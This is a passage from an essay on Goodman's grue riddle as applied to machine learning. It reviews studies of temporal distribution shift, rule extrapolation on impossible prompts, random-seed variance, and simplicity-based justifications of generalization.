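In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) tested how well CLIP models perform on pictures newer than their training data. They used 12.7 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, which publishes regular snapshots of the web, and dated each pair by the earliest snapshot that contained it. The dates range from 2014 to 2022.

The researchers built two dated tests from these pairs. In the retrieval test, a model gets 4,000 pairs from one period and must match images to their captions. The classification test uses ImageNet's classes. The researchers kept a picture if its caption named exactly one class and was close in meaning to that class's definition. They didn't use a CLIP model to choose the pictures because that could have biased the selection.

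They then compared OpenAI's CLIP models, whose data ends in 2020, with OpenCLIP models whose data runs to 2022:

| Test | OpenAI's models compared with the newer ones |
|---|---|
| Retrieval, pairs from 2021–2022 | About 8% worse |
| Retrieval, captions that mention COVID-19 | A wider gap |
| Retrieval, pictures from Flickr | Similar |
| Classification, all ImageNet classes | About 1% worse |
| Classification, motor vehicles | 4% or 7% worse (the paper gives both figures) |
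| ImageNet's usual shifted test sets | Slightly more robust |

The usual test sets didn't reveal the problem because they never change. OpenAI had tested CLIP on them by early 2021, so they contain almost nothing newer than CLIP's training data. Most ImageNet classes also look much the same from year to year.

The two groups of models differ in the source of their data as well as its age. The OpenCLIP models were trained on data from Common Crawl, which also supplied the test pairs, so their training data may have included some of those pairs. But Garg and colleagues removed the test pairs, retrained such models and got the same pattern. A shared source also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI's models did worse on pairs from 2021–2022 than on pairs from 2014–2016, while the OpenCLIP models did about equally well on both.

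The researchers also trained models on data up to a known year. In their largest experiment, retrieval accuracy averaged 68.5% on pairs from the last year of training and 57.1% on pairs from later years. Classification accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 54.3%. Both drops are probably overstated, because the models with the earliest cutoffs had trained the least and count the most in the average for later years.

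Choosing training data to raise benchmark scores can make this worse. One popular filter keeps image-text pairs that an existing CLIP model rates as well matched and whose images resemble ImageNet's. Garg and colleagues found that it kept a larger share of the old pairs than of the new ones. Models trained on data filtered this way did 6% better on standard tests than models trained on lightly filtered data, but over 5% worse on the dated retrieval test.

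### A changed world or a wrong rule

A model can do worse on data from after its training cutoff because it lacks information, even if it hasn't learned a grue-like rule. For example, no rule learned from captions written before 2020 would let a model work out what "COVID-19" refers to.

Changed facts are almost the reverse of Goodman's case. In a grue-like failure, the correct rule stays the same and the model departs from it under new conditions. Suppose instead that a country elects a new president after a model's training ends, and the model still names the old one. The model has projected the past in the most straightforward way, like a gemmologist who expects the next emerald to be green, but the world changed at *t*.

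The dated pictures mix these cases. Garg and colleagues noticed that older pictures labelled "mask" tended to show masquerade masks and newer ones surgical masks. Newer pictures also show more objects in everyday settings and fewer centred on a white background. A model that fails to recognise a 2022 car may never have seen that design, or it may have relied on the white background. Only the second would be a grue-like failure, and overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two.

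Research on text has gone further in separating the two. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 114 monthly Common Crawl snapshots, one after another. On Wikipedia, they scored predictions of names separately for facts that changed between two versions and facts that didn't. Mixing old text into each month's training could hurt performance on fast-moving subjects, such as the programming library PyTorch, but it helped on mathematics and on NumPy, a more stable library. Old text teaches mistakes when its answers have gone out of date, but otherwise it simply gives the model more practice.

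*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested eight language models on medical questions whose answers had changed as new evidence emerged. The models often gave the outdated answer, because older literature dominated their training data.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured the effect of time on general web text. They pretrained a separate model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of three web collections. Let *L*(*s*, *t*) be the loss on text from year *t* of the model trained on year *s*. They calculated

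excess loss = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*)

which allows for some years being harder to predict than others. Excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the distance between them. It was larger when a model trained on an earlier year predicted a later one than the other way round. That makes sense, because people in 2020 still wrote about 2015, but nobody in 2015 wrote about the events of 2020.

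A rule that switched at a date, as "grue" does, would make the loss jump instead of rising smoothly. However, an average over the whole web could hide a jump on a few questions. Some of the shift also came from changes in how the data was collected rather than changes in the world. In 2017, Common Crawl began to cover many more sites, and the number of websites doubled in one of the three collections and tripled in the other two.

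The difficulty of a test can also change over time. Thomas and colleagues found that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse at predicting citations for newer scientific papers, but better on newer news questions. The news questions stop in 2020, years before these models appeared, so a training cutoff can't explain the improvement.

Some declines after the cutoff may also reflect how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions that a language model had written from research papers spanning 26 months, and reported no drop after the cutoff. On a coding benchmark where others had reported a clear drop, rewording the problems without changing their solutions removed the drop. Rewording should not have helped if the models had learned a way of solving problems that failed after a certain date. More likely, they had memorized some of the older questions,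 though rewording may also have made the newer ones easier.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces language models trained only on Polish texts from before 1918, cites a 2021 finding that language models do worse on text from after their training period and that increasing model size alone doesn't fix this. This is unsurprising, since the missing information isn't in the training data.

This evidence suggests that later dates are less of a problem for models than Goodman's example implies. Most of the measured losses have ordinary explanations, such as new words, changed facts and memorized questions. But these tests weren't designed to find date-dependent rules. A more direct test would ask questions whose answers never change and vary only the date mentioned in the prompt.

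### Prompts that the training data can't contain

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that even a perfect score on the test data does not fully determine how a language model behaves. Their example is an artificial language whose only strings are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Every string follows two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b.

Let *p* be the true distribution of strings and *q* the model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far *q* is from *p*:

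KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

The sum runs over all strings *x*. A model's expected test loss is this divergence plus a constant that depends only on *p*, so a divergence of zero means the lowest possible loss.

Now take the string abaabb, which breaks the second rule and never occurs. A language model builds its probability one letter at a time:

*q*(abaabb) = *q*(a) × *q*(b | a) × *q*(a | ab) × *q*(a | aba) × *q*(b | abaa) × …

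If the divergence is zero, *q* gives this string a probability of zero, as *p* does. The third factor ensures this by itself, because a perfect model never adds an a after ab. The whole product is then zero whatever the later factors are. But those later factors are exactly what determines the model's answer when a user types abaa as a prompt. Two perfect models can therefore behave like this:

| Prompt | Can training strings start this way? | Model 1 adds | Model 2 adds |
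|---|---|---|---|
| aaabb | Yes | b | b |
| abaa | No | bb | Nothing |

Model 1 still follows the rule about equal numbers, since abaabb has three of each letter, but Model 2 does not. This is the *f* and *f′* construction again, with the possible prompts as *S*. Minimal loss determines how a model continues every prompt that can occur, and it stops the model from producing a forbidden string from scratch, but it doesn't determine how the model continues a prompt that already breaks a rule.

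Reizinger and colleagues then trained small Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on this language. They gave each model eight-letter prompts that broke the second rule and counted how often it still finished with equal numbers of a's and b's. Two comparison groups received extra training on such prompts:

| Training | Loss on held-out strings | Finished with equal numbers |
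|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Plus broken prompts with unequal endings | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Plus broken prompts with equal endings | 0.0199 | 83% |

The models' test losses are nearly the same, but their behaviour ranges from never following the rule to usually following it, so you couldn't identify a model that never follows the rule from its test loss. The comparison models had extra data, so their scores don't show that ordinary training could produce such a model.

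Real text is messier than this language, and few prompts have a probability of exactly zero, so Reizinger and colleagues prove a second result about prompts that are very rare. It concerns in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. They take a model that can do this and change it only on prompts that consist of *n* solved examples and a new question. On those prompts, they move the probabilities of the two most likely answers almost to their average, leaving the wrong answer slightly more likely.

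The change cuts the probability of any answer by at most about half, so it adds to the divergence at most about log 2, or 0.69, times the frequency of these prompts. If they make up a billionth of the text, that is at most about 0.0000000007. The altered model gets all of these prompts wrong, but no practical test on ordinary text would detect this. The proof applies to a simplified kind of artificial text, in which prompts of this form become exponentially rarer as *n* grows.

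As with cows on sand, unlimited data would correct a model on rare prompts but not on impossible ones.

### What different architectures do with impossible prompts

The ordinary models often followed the equal-numbers rule even though their training didn't reward it. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, looked for such preferences in six artificial languages and five architectures. Each language combines two rules. The researchers gave the models prompts that broke one rule and checked whether the finished string followed the other. The table gives the results, in percent, for the Transformer, the LSTM and Mamba, a newer architecture that doesn't use the Transformer's attention mechanism. "Chance" is the score of a model that picks every symbol at random.

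| Training strings | Rule that can still be followed | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 86 | 59 | 45 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 100 | 96 | 7 |
| a's, then equally many b's | Equal numbers | 15 | 38 | 30 | 66 |
| a's, b's, then c's, equally many of each | Equal numbers | 0.3 | 7 | 10 | 19 |
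| Round and square brackets, correctly nested | Square brackets nest | 13 | 54 | 64 | 98 |
| Round and square brackets, paired but free to overlap | Square brackets pair up | 13 | 100 | 68 | 98 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative. All three architectures followed both rules every time on prompts that can occur in those languages, but on impossible prompts they followed the remaining rule at very different rates, all above chance. Since the training data was the same, the difference must come from the inductive bias of each architecture and its training settings.

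The Transformer's poor results in the first two rows have a different cause. It followed the even-number rule on only 39% and 16% of the ordinary prompts, so it had not reliably learned the rule, even though its test loss was almost the same as the LSTM's. Transformers are known to have trouble telling odd counts from even ones.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern because each architecture had only five runs, the results varied considerably between them, and the researchers reported the highest accuracies. This may partly explain why the Transformer scored 66% here and 43.7% in the earlier experiment on the same language.

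To explain why a learner might keep one rule after another breaks, Mészáros and colleagues describe an ideal learner that prefers simple explanations. It considers every computer program that could have generated the training data. If *K*ᵢ is the length in bits of program *i*, the program's weight after training is proportional to

2^(−*K*ᵢ) × *p*ᵢ(training data)

The learner then averages the programs' predictions using these weights. Suppose two programs fit the training strings equally well but disagree about abaa, and one is ten bits shorter. The shorter one gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. More strings from the same language multiply both weights by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same and the initial preference for the shorter program always decides the answer about abaa.

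Nobody can run this ideal learner, because finding the shortest program is impossible in general. Real networks show some sign of resembling it. During training, the Transformer first learned the simpler rule, to put a's before b's, and only later matched their numbers. But a shared preference for short programs can't explain why the LSTM did better with even numbers and the Transformer with equal numbers, so what counts as simple seems to depend on the architecture.

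### Same data, different random seeds

Even with the architecture fixed, chance affects what a model does outside its training data. Reizinger and colleagues trained 20 ordinary Transformers that differed only in their random seed, and the rate at which each model followed the equal-numbers rule ranged from 34% to 63%.

An average can hide that different runs learned different rules. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models with 80 seeds on the question task, in which a linear and a hierarchical rule both fit the training data. On several data mixtures, accuracy on new questions clustered near 0% and 100%, the scores that the two rules produce. On one mixture, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models reached 100% and a few fell to 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but they didn't all apply the same one.

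Qin and colleagues also found that whenever a run's accuracy on new questions stabilized, it was at either 0% or 100%. As with the 100 BERT models, ordinary testing could not have distinguished the runs.

Both studies used tiny artificial languages, and broad pretraining might reduce the role of chance. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size, all on the same large and varied collection of English text. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests but often gave different answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, ended up at about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. On a test with four equally popular answers, that means agreeing on about 62% of the questions.

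Some of those differences come from guesses on questions too hard for small models, so not all of them are evidence of different rules. In a test closer to the question here, Yang and Park fine-tuned two sizes of these models on facts about invented people, cities and countries. The models learned, for example, which city a person was linked to and which country that city was linked to, then had to connect the two for people whose facts they had never combined in training. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across pretraining seeds for the 160-million-parameter models, and from 30% to 54% for the 410-million-parameter models.

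The wider range at the larger size may be partly due to faulty training, because van der Wal and colleagues found sudden loss jumps and unusual accuracy in two of the ten larger models. At the smaller size, training the worst model to match a good one's internal encodings raised its score from 22% to 40%, so it could have done much better with the same architecture and fine-tuning facts.

Choosing the model with the lowest pretraining loss doesn't reliably fix the problem. Of Yang and Park's 278 small models, 15 got at least 30% of the mixed city questions right. Only 2 of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest loss, about as many as random selection would give.

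Larger models trained from different seeds may agree more with each other, at least on ordinary text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the divergence between the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions moved apart early in training, then slowly converged again in the larger models but never in the smaller ones. Agreement was weakest on rare words, for which the models had the least training data.

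The evidence above a billion parameters is thin and mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly between models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when they were trained on the same text in the same order from different starting weights. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on standard tests. But standard tests may not distinguish between models that learned different rules, and three runs are very few. If one run in ten learned a different rule, three runs would include no such case 73% of the time.

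## Whether broad experience answers Goodman's question

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can fit the same data and still learn different rules. That alone makes it doubtful that broad data could determine which generalizations deserve trust. But there are three serious arguments that it can: varied data might contradict every bad rule, human text might pass on concepts that people have learned to rely on, or training might favor one simple rule over a bad rule that needs many exceptions.

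### Contradicting every bad rule

The elimination argument has three premises:

1. Every spurious rule gives a wrong answer under some condition.
2. Varied enough data includes that condition.
3. A learner that fits the data gives up every rule that the data contradicts.

The premise that every spurious rule fails somewhere is hard to deny, since a rule that never failed would do no harm. The premise that learners give up rules that fail is less certain. A large network can keep a shortcut and memorize the exceptions, and BERT mostly kept using word overlap despite a few hundred counterexamples.

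A worse problem with the premise about varied data is that a single dataset may not conflict with every spurious rule, even though each rule conflicts with some possible dataset. As long as the dataset leaves any condition uncovered, there is a rule that departs from the intended one only in that condition.

If pictures differ in ten two-valued factors, such as day or night and grass or sand, there are 1,024 combinations and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for giving each combination one of two labels. Each new combination in the training data eliminates half of the remaining rules. After 1,023 combinations, two rules remain, and they give the last combination different labels. With thirty factors, there are more than a billion combinations to cover.

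The natural reply is that a learner would never adopt most of these rules, and only the ones it would adopt matter. For example, a learner that always goes by a single factor, in one direction or the other, or else gives the same answer every time has only 22 rules to choose from. Three pictures are enough to single out the animal's shape: a typical cow, a typical camel, and a cow whose other nine factors are all typical of camels. The third picture contradicts nine spurious rules at once. A learner that could adopt any rule would still have 2¹⁰²¹ left after the same three pictures.

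Elimination can work with little data, but only for a learner that doesn't consider most of the alternatives. The reply therefore depends on a premise about inductive bias, which real networks don't satisfy nearly as well as the learner with 22 rules. Small image networks handled new combinations reliably only after training on more than three quarters of the possible combinations. The ten diffusion models trained on the same arrows also showed that we can't tell from the training data which alternatives a network would adopt.

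Some philosophers see this as a general limit. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner beats another on average over all possible problems. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that they formalize Goodman's riddle and not Hume's older problem of induction. *Machine Learning and the Philosophical Problems of Induction* takes the same view and concludes that the long debate about grue bears directly on machine learning.

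### Words with a record

Goodman's own solution, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), depends on how people have used words in the past. A word is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another word for the same things, to make predictions. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, Goodman keeps the one whose words are much better entrenched. People have often used "green" to make predictions and almost never used "grue", so he keeps "all emeralds are green".

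The record has to be one of use, because before *t* the two words are equally successful.

Pretraining might pass this record on. Captions and web pages describe the world in entrenched words, and a model that learns to match or predict this text has to pick up many of the distinctions those words mark. Text can also influence which rule a model adopts later, as the midtraining documents did for the model that assigned ships to routes.

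But spurious features are usually well entrenched too. People have used "grass", "snow" and "blond" in predictions for as long as they have used "cow". Goodman's rule doesn't favor either of two hypotheses whose words are equally entrenched, so it can exclude grue and still allow a model to identify cows by grass.

A defender could reply that whole generalizations, not just words, have a history of use. For example, people have long assumed that a cow on a beach is still a cow, and plenty of text reflects this. But it is difficult to get a network to apply what it has absorbed, as BERT's trouble with subjects and objects showed.

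Scorzato also asks how to count past uses, such as whether an experiment that someone can repeat at home thousands of times a day should count as much as one that the physics laboratory CERN spent twenty years preparing. An old theory with many corrections would also be better entrenched than a new one that is simpler and accurate. Pretraining comes close to the crudest method, counting how often something appears in the text, which can favor outdated medical answers over current ones.

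The argument is strongest where people's usage decides the right answer. Whether a tattoo of a dog counts as a sketch depends on what people mean by "sketch", so a model that has learned their usage has the best guide available. The argument is weaker for predicting the colour of the next emerald, because that doesn't depend on how people use words.

### Features without names

Even a model that uses people's words correctly may not be using their concepts. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects Goodman's riddle to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network err. In a well-known case, a change too small for people to see led a network to label a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

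Experiments that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019 suggested that such mistakes can come from features that help predict the right class but that people can't recognize. Researchers had first blamed overfitting, meaning that the network had learned accidents of its training set. Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a network took them for another class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network still did well on ordinary photographs. When the team instead removed the features that people can't recognize, networks became harder to fool but less accurate.

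A network's answer "panda" may depend on a pattern that nobody has named or used in a prediction. Such a pattern has no entrenchment, yet it helps classify new photographs correctly. This counts against the idea that captions pass on human concepts along with human words, and against Goodman's rule as a complete guide to which features support good predictions.

The philosopher W. V. Quine offered a reason to favor green that doesn't depend on counting words. In a passage of "Natural Kinds" (1969) reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes people's sense of similarity as part of their animal endowment. Insofar as it fits the regularities of nature, he says, it is presumably a product of natural selection. It changes as a person grows up, and science eventually replaces it with standards based on scientific hypotheses.

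Buckner explains that evolution gives people some reason to trust the features that strike them as natural, because noticing those features helped their ancestors survive. But this doesn't rule out good predictions based on other features. Our ancestors' survival didn't depend on predicting how proteins fold, for instance, yet the neural network AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. Buckner speculates that networks predict folding using complex patterns spread across the whole protein, similar to the features behind adversarial examples.

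Goodman's problem also applies to natural selection. All our ancestors lived before *t*, so any who sorted stones by "grue" would have picked out the same ones as those who sorted by "green". A sense of green may have won because it takes less effort to use without tracking time, but that isn't evidence that it will be more accurate after *t*. Pretraining has the same problem, since it favors features that worked on data collected up to some date.

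John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) that successful AI must solve some philosophical problems and evade others, and he put Quine's among those to evade. Pretraining arguably evades it by giving a model a working sense of similarity without anyone having to define a natural kind.

Buckner worries that some unnamed features may be artifacts, patterns that predict well but come partly from the way a system processes its input. His example is a cycling route through a German forest where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

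To detect artifacts, he suggests training several different kinds of network and checking whether they all find the same feature. He also suggests intervening, because changing a real cause changes its effects, whereas taking medicine for the aura changes nothing about the forest.

Agreement between networks is weaker evidence when they share training data, since many CLIP models had trouble with the same animals on the same backgrounds. Intervention works better in these cases. A cow moved from grass to sand is still a cow, so comparing the model's answers before and after the move shows whether it relied on the ground. This only tests features that someone thought to change.

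### One rule instead of many patches

The simplicity argument has an advantage over elimination because it doesn't require the data to contradict every alternative. Its premises are that varied data makes the intended rule the shortest one that fits, that networks tend to learn short rules, and that there is reason to trust short rules.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule for recognizing cows by shape takes 1,000 bits to describe and a rule that goes by the ground takes 100. If every cow stands on grass, the ground rule is much shorter. But each kind of exception, such as cows on beaches, adds a 20-bit patch to the ground rule. After 45 patches the two rules are equally long, and one more makes the shape rule shorter. A rule that goes by shape everywhere except on the Moon also needs a patch, so a preference for simpler rules favors the plain shape rule over it, even though no picture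 of a cow on the Moon exists.

Varied data doesn't always favor the intended rule. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, more diversity sometimes led models to learn the wrong one. The evidence that networks favor short rules is also mixed, since a Transformer and an LSTM trained on the same strings followed different rules when given prompts that couldn't occur in the training data.

Why should anyone trust a short rule? According to *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019), learning theory answers Goodman with Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. There is some mathematics behind this. At most 2ᵏ rules have a description of *k* bits. A rule that gets more than a share ε of cases wrong will fit *m* random examples with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. The chance that any such bad rule fits them all is therefore below

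2ᵏ(1 − ε)ᵐ

With about 70,000 examples, the chance that any 1,000-bit rule with an error rate above 1% fits them all is below 1%. A short rule that fits the examples is trustworthy here because there are few short rules, so a bad one is unlikely to fit by luck.

The bound holds for any language fixed before anyone sees the data, so even a speaker who grew up with "grue" could use it. This is possible because the bound covers only new cases from the same source as the examples, where green and grue agree. It no longer applies once conditions change.

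*Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* adds that Occam's razor does not protect against feedback loops. If a model uses arrest records to decide where to send police, the police presence may lead to more arrests there. The new records then seem to confirm the model, however simple or misguided its rule is.

### Simple in which language?

Goodman's reply to the simplicity argument is that a rule's length depends on the language it is written in. The same problem arises in the example of cats and dogs with a red corner pixel. Aaronson and colleagues rely on rules that use only a few features, and by that measure the ordinary rule is simpler because it needs only the animal, while the rule that swaps its answers when the pixel is absent also needs the pixel. But suppose the learner's two inputs are instead the pixel and a feature whose value is "cat" for cats with a red pixel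 and for dogs without one. The swapping rule then needs only that feature, and the ordinary rule needs both inputs.

Scorzato describes a more extreme version of the trick, in which one defines a symbol Ξ so that "Ξ = 0" is equivalent to all of a theory's assumptions together. Any theory, however absurd, can then be written as one short equation.

Complexity theory shows that the choice of language has a limited effect on a rule's length. If two languages can express the same things, the basic words of each can be defined once in the other and then reused. If those definitions take 50 bits, changing languages alters the length of any rule by at most about 50 bits. That hardly matters for a rule a million bits long, so vocabulary has little effect on how much data a complicated problem requires. But a rule and its grue-like alternative may differ by only a few dozen bits, and then the choice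 of language can still determine which one counts as simpler.

A similar limit appears in *Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive physics from the theory of short programs. It compares a yes-or-no property with a grue-like version that reverses after a very large number of observations. One of its theorems is, roughly, that a property that has held in the past will very probably continue to hold, and this applies to both versions. The paper resolves the conflict by noting that the theorem's guarantee holds only after enough observations, but an observer can't tell from the theorem whether that point has arrived.

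Scorzato's solution restricts the language according to what people can measure directly. A single direct measurement gives a value with one unbroken margin of error, such as 20 ± 1 °C, never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". If someone examines a green stone very close to *t* with a slightly imprecise clock, the result is one small region in terms of colour and time. In terms of "grue" and "bleen", that region splits in two, because the stone is grue if the examination came before *t* and bleen if after.

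Grue is therefore something to work out from a colour and a time, not something to measure directly with the same precision. A detector built to register grue directly would have to be less precise, or else rely on new physical assumptions. Scorzato uses this restriction to define the complexity of a theory *M* as

*C*(*M*) = the smallest length of *P*(*M*′), over all formulations *M*′ equivalent to *M*

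Here *P*(*M*′) is the list of assumptions, including which quantities are directly measurable and how precisely. Two formulations are equivalent only if they agree in logic and in the precision of every measurement. "Ξ = 0" usually doesn't meet that condition, and the grue theory needs extra assumptions to meet it. Between two equally accurate theories, scientists should keep the one with the lower *C*.

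He applies the same idea to a German joke that the city of Bielefeld doesn't exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer could define "Ξ-people" as everyone who doesn't make that claim, and then say simply that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to replace "people" with "Ξ-people" throughout science, researchers would have to record in every survey whether the respondents had lived in Bielefeld.

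Scorzato's criterion answers the grue problem well, but it helps less with spurious features such as the grass under a cow. A program can calculate either an animal's shape or the colour of the ground from the light that a camera records, and neither calculation needs a hidden date like the one in grue. If every known cow stood on grass, a rule based on the colour of the ground would be just as accurate as one based on shape and probably shorter, so the criterion would favour it.

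Besides adding exceptions, broad experience can change that comparison by providing knowledge that new explanations can build on. Scorzato considers a theory of rockets that adds one assumption to general physics. It beats a shorter, separate theory of rockets because scientists need general physics anyway. Likewise, a model that already recognizes horses and dogs by shape has to learn little more to recognize cows the same way. But it has probably learned to recognize grass as well, which also makes it easier to use grass as a shortcut for identifying cows. This could be one reason why more pretraining text didn't reliably lead language models to prefer grammar over surface wording.

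### Explaining success and justifying trust

Scorzato's criterion describes how scientists choose theories, but he doesn't claim that simple theories will keep succeeding. He thinks that demanding proof of future success returns us to Hume's problem of why past regularities should justify any predictions, which he doesn't expect anyone to solve.

The same distinction between explanation and justification applies to a trained model. An explanation of its success identifies what made it right in the cases people have checked, while a justification gives a reason to rely on it in a case nobody has checked. An explanation can reduce trust. For example, CLIP recognizes sketches so well largely because its training data includes drawings, and knowing this is a reason to trust it less with a style that the data lacks. Conversely, good results on a random sample justify trust in more cases from the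 same source, even if nobody can explain which features the model uses.

Justifying broad training by its record requires another induction, from the many new conditions that broadly trained models have handled to the next one. Every success to date also fits a grue-like rival hypothesis, that such models work under the kinds of change researchers have tested so far and fail under others.

People's experience is finite too, and nobody has proved that "green" will remain a good word for predictions after *t*. Goodman didn't ask for such a proof. It would therefore be unfair to distrust a model merely because some grue-like rule fits everything it was trained on. A better reason for distrust would be evidence that the model has adopted such a rule, or that similar models adopt different rules. People also have long experience of how other people apply a word like "cow" to unfamiliar cases.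 They have much less experience of how a network will do so, and the network's answers on familiar cases can't make up for that.
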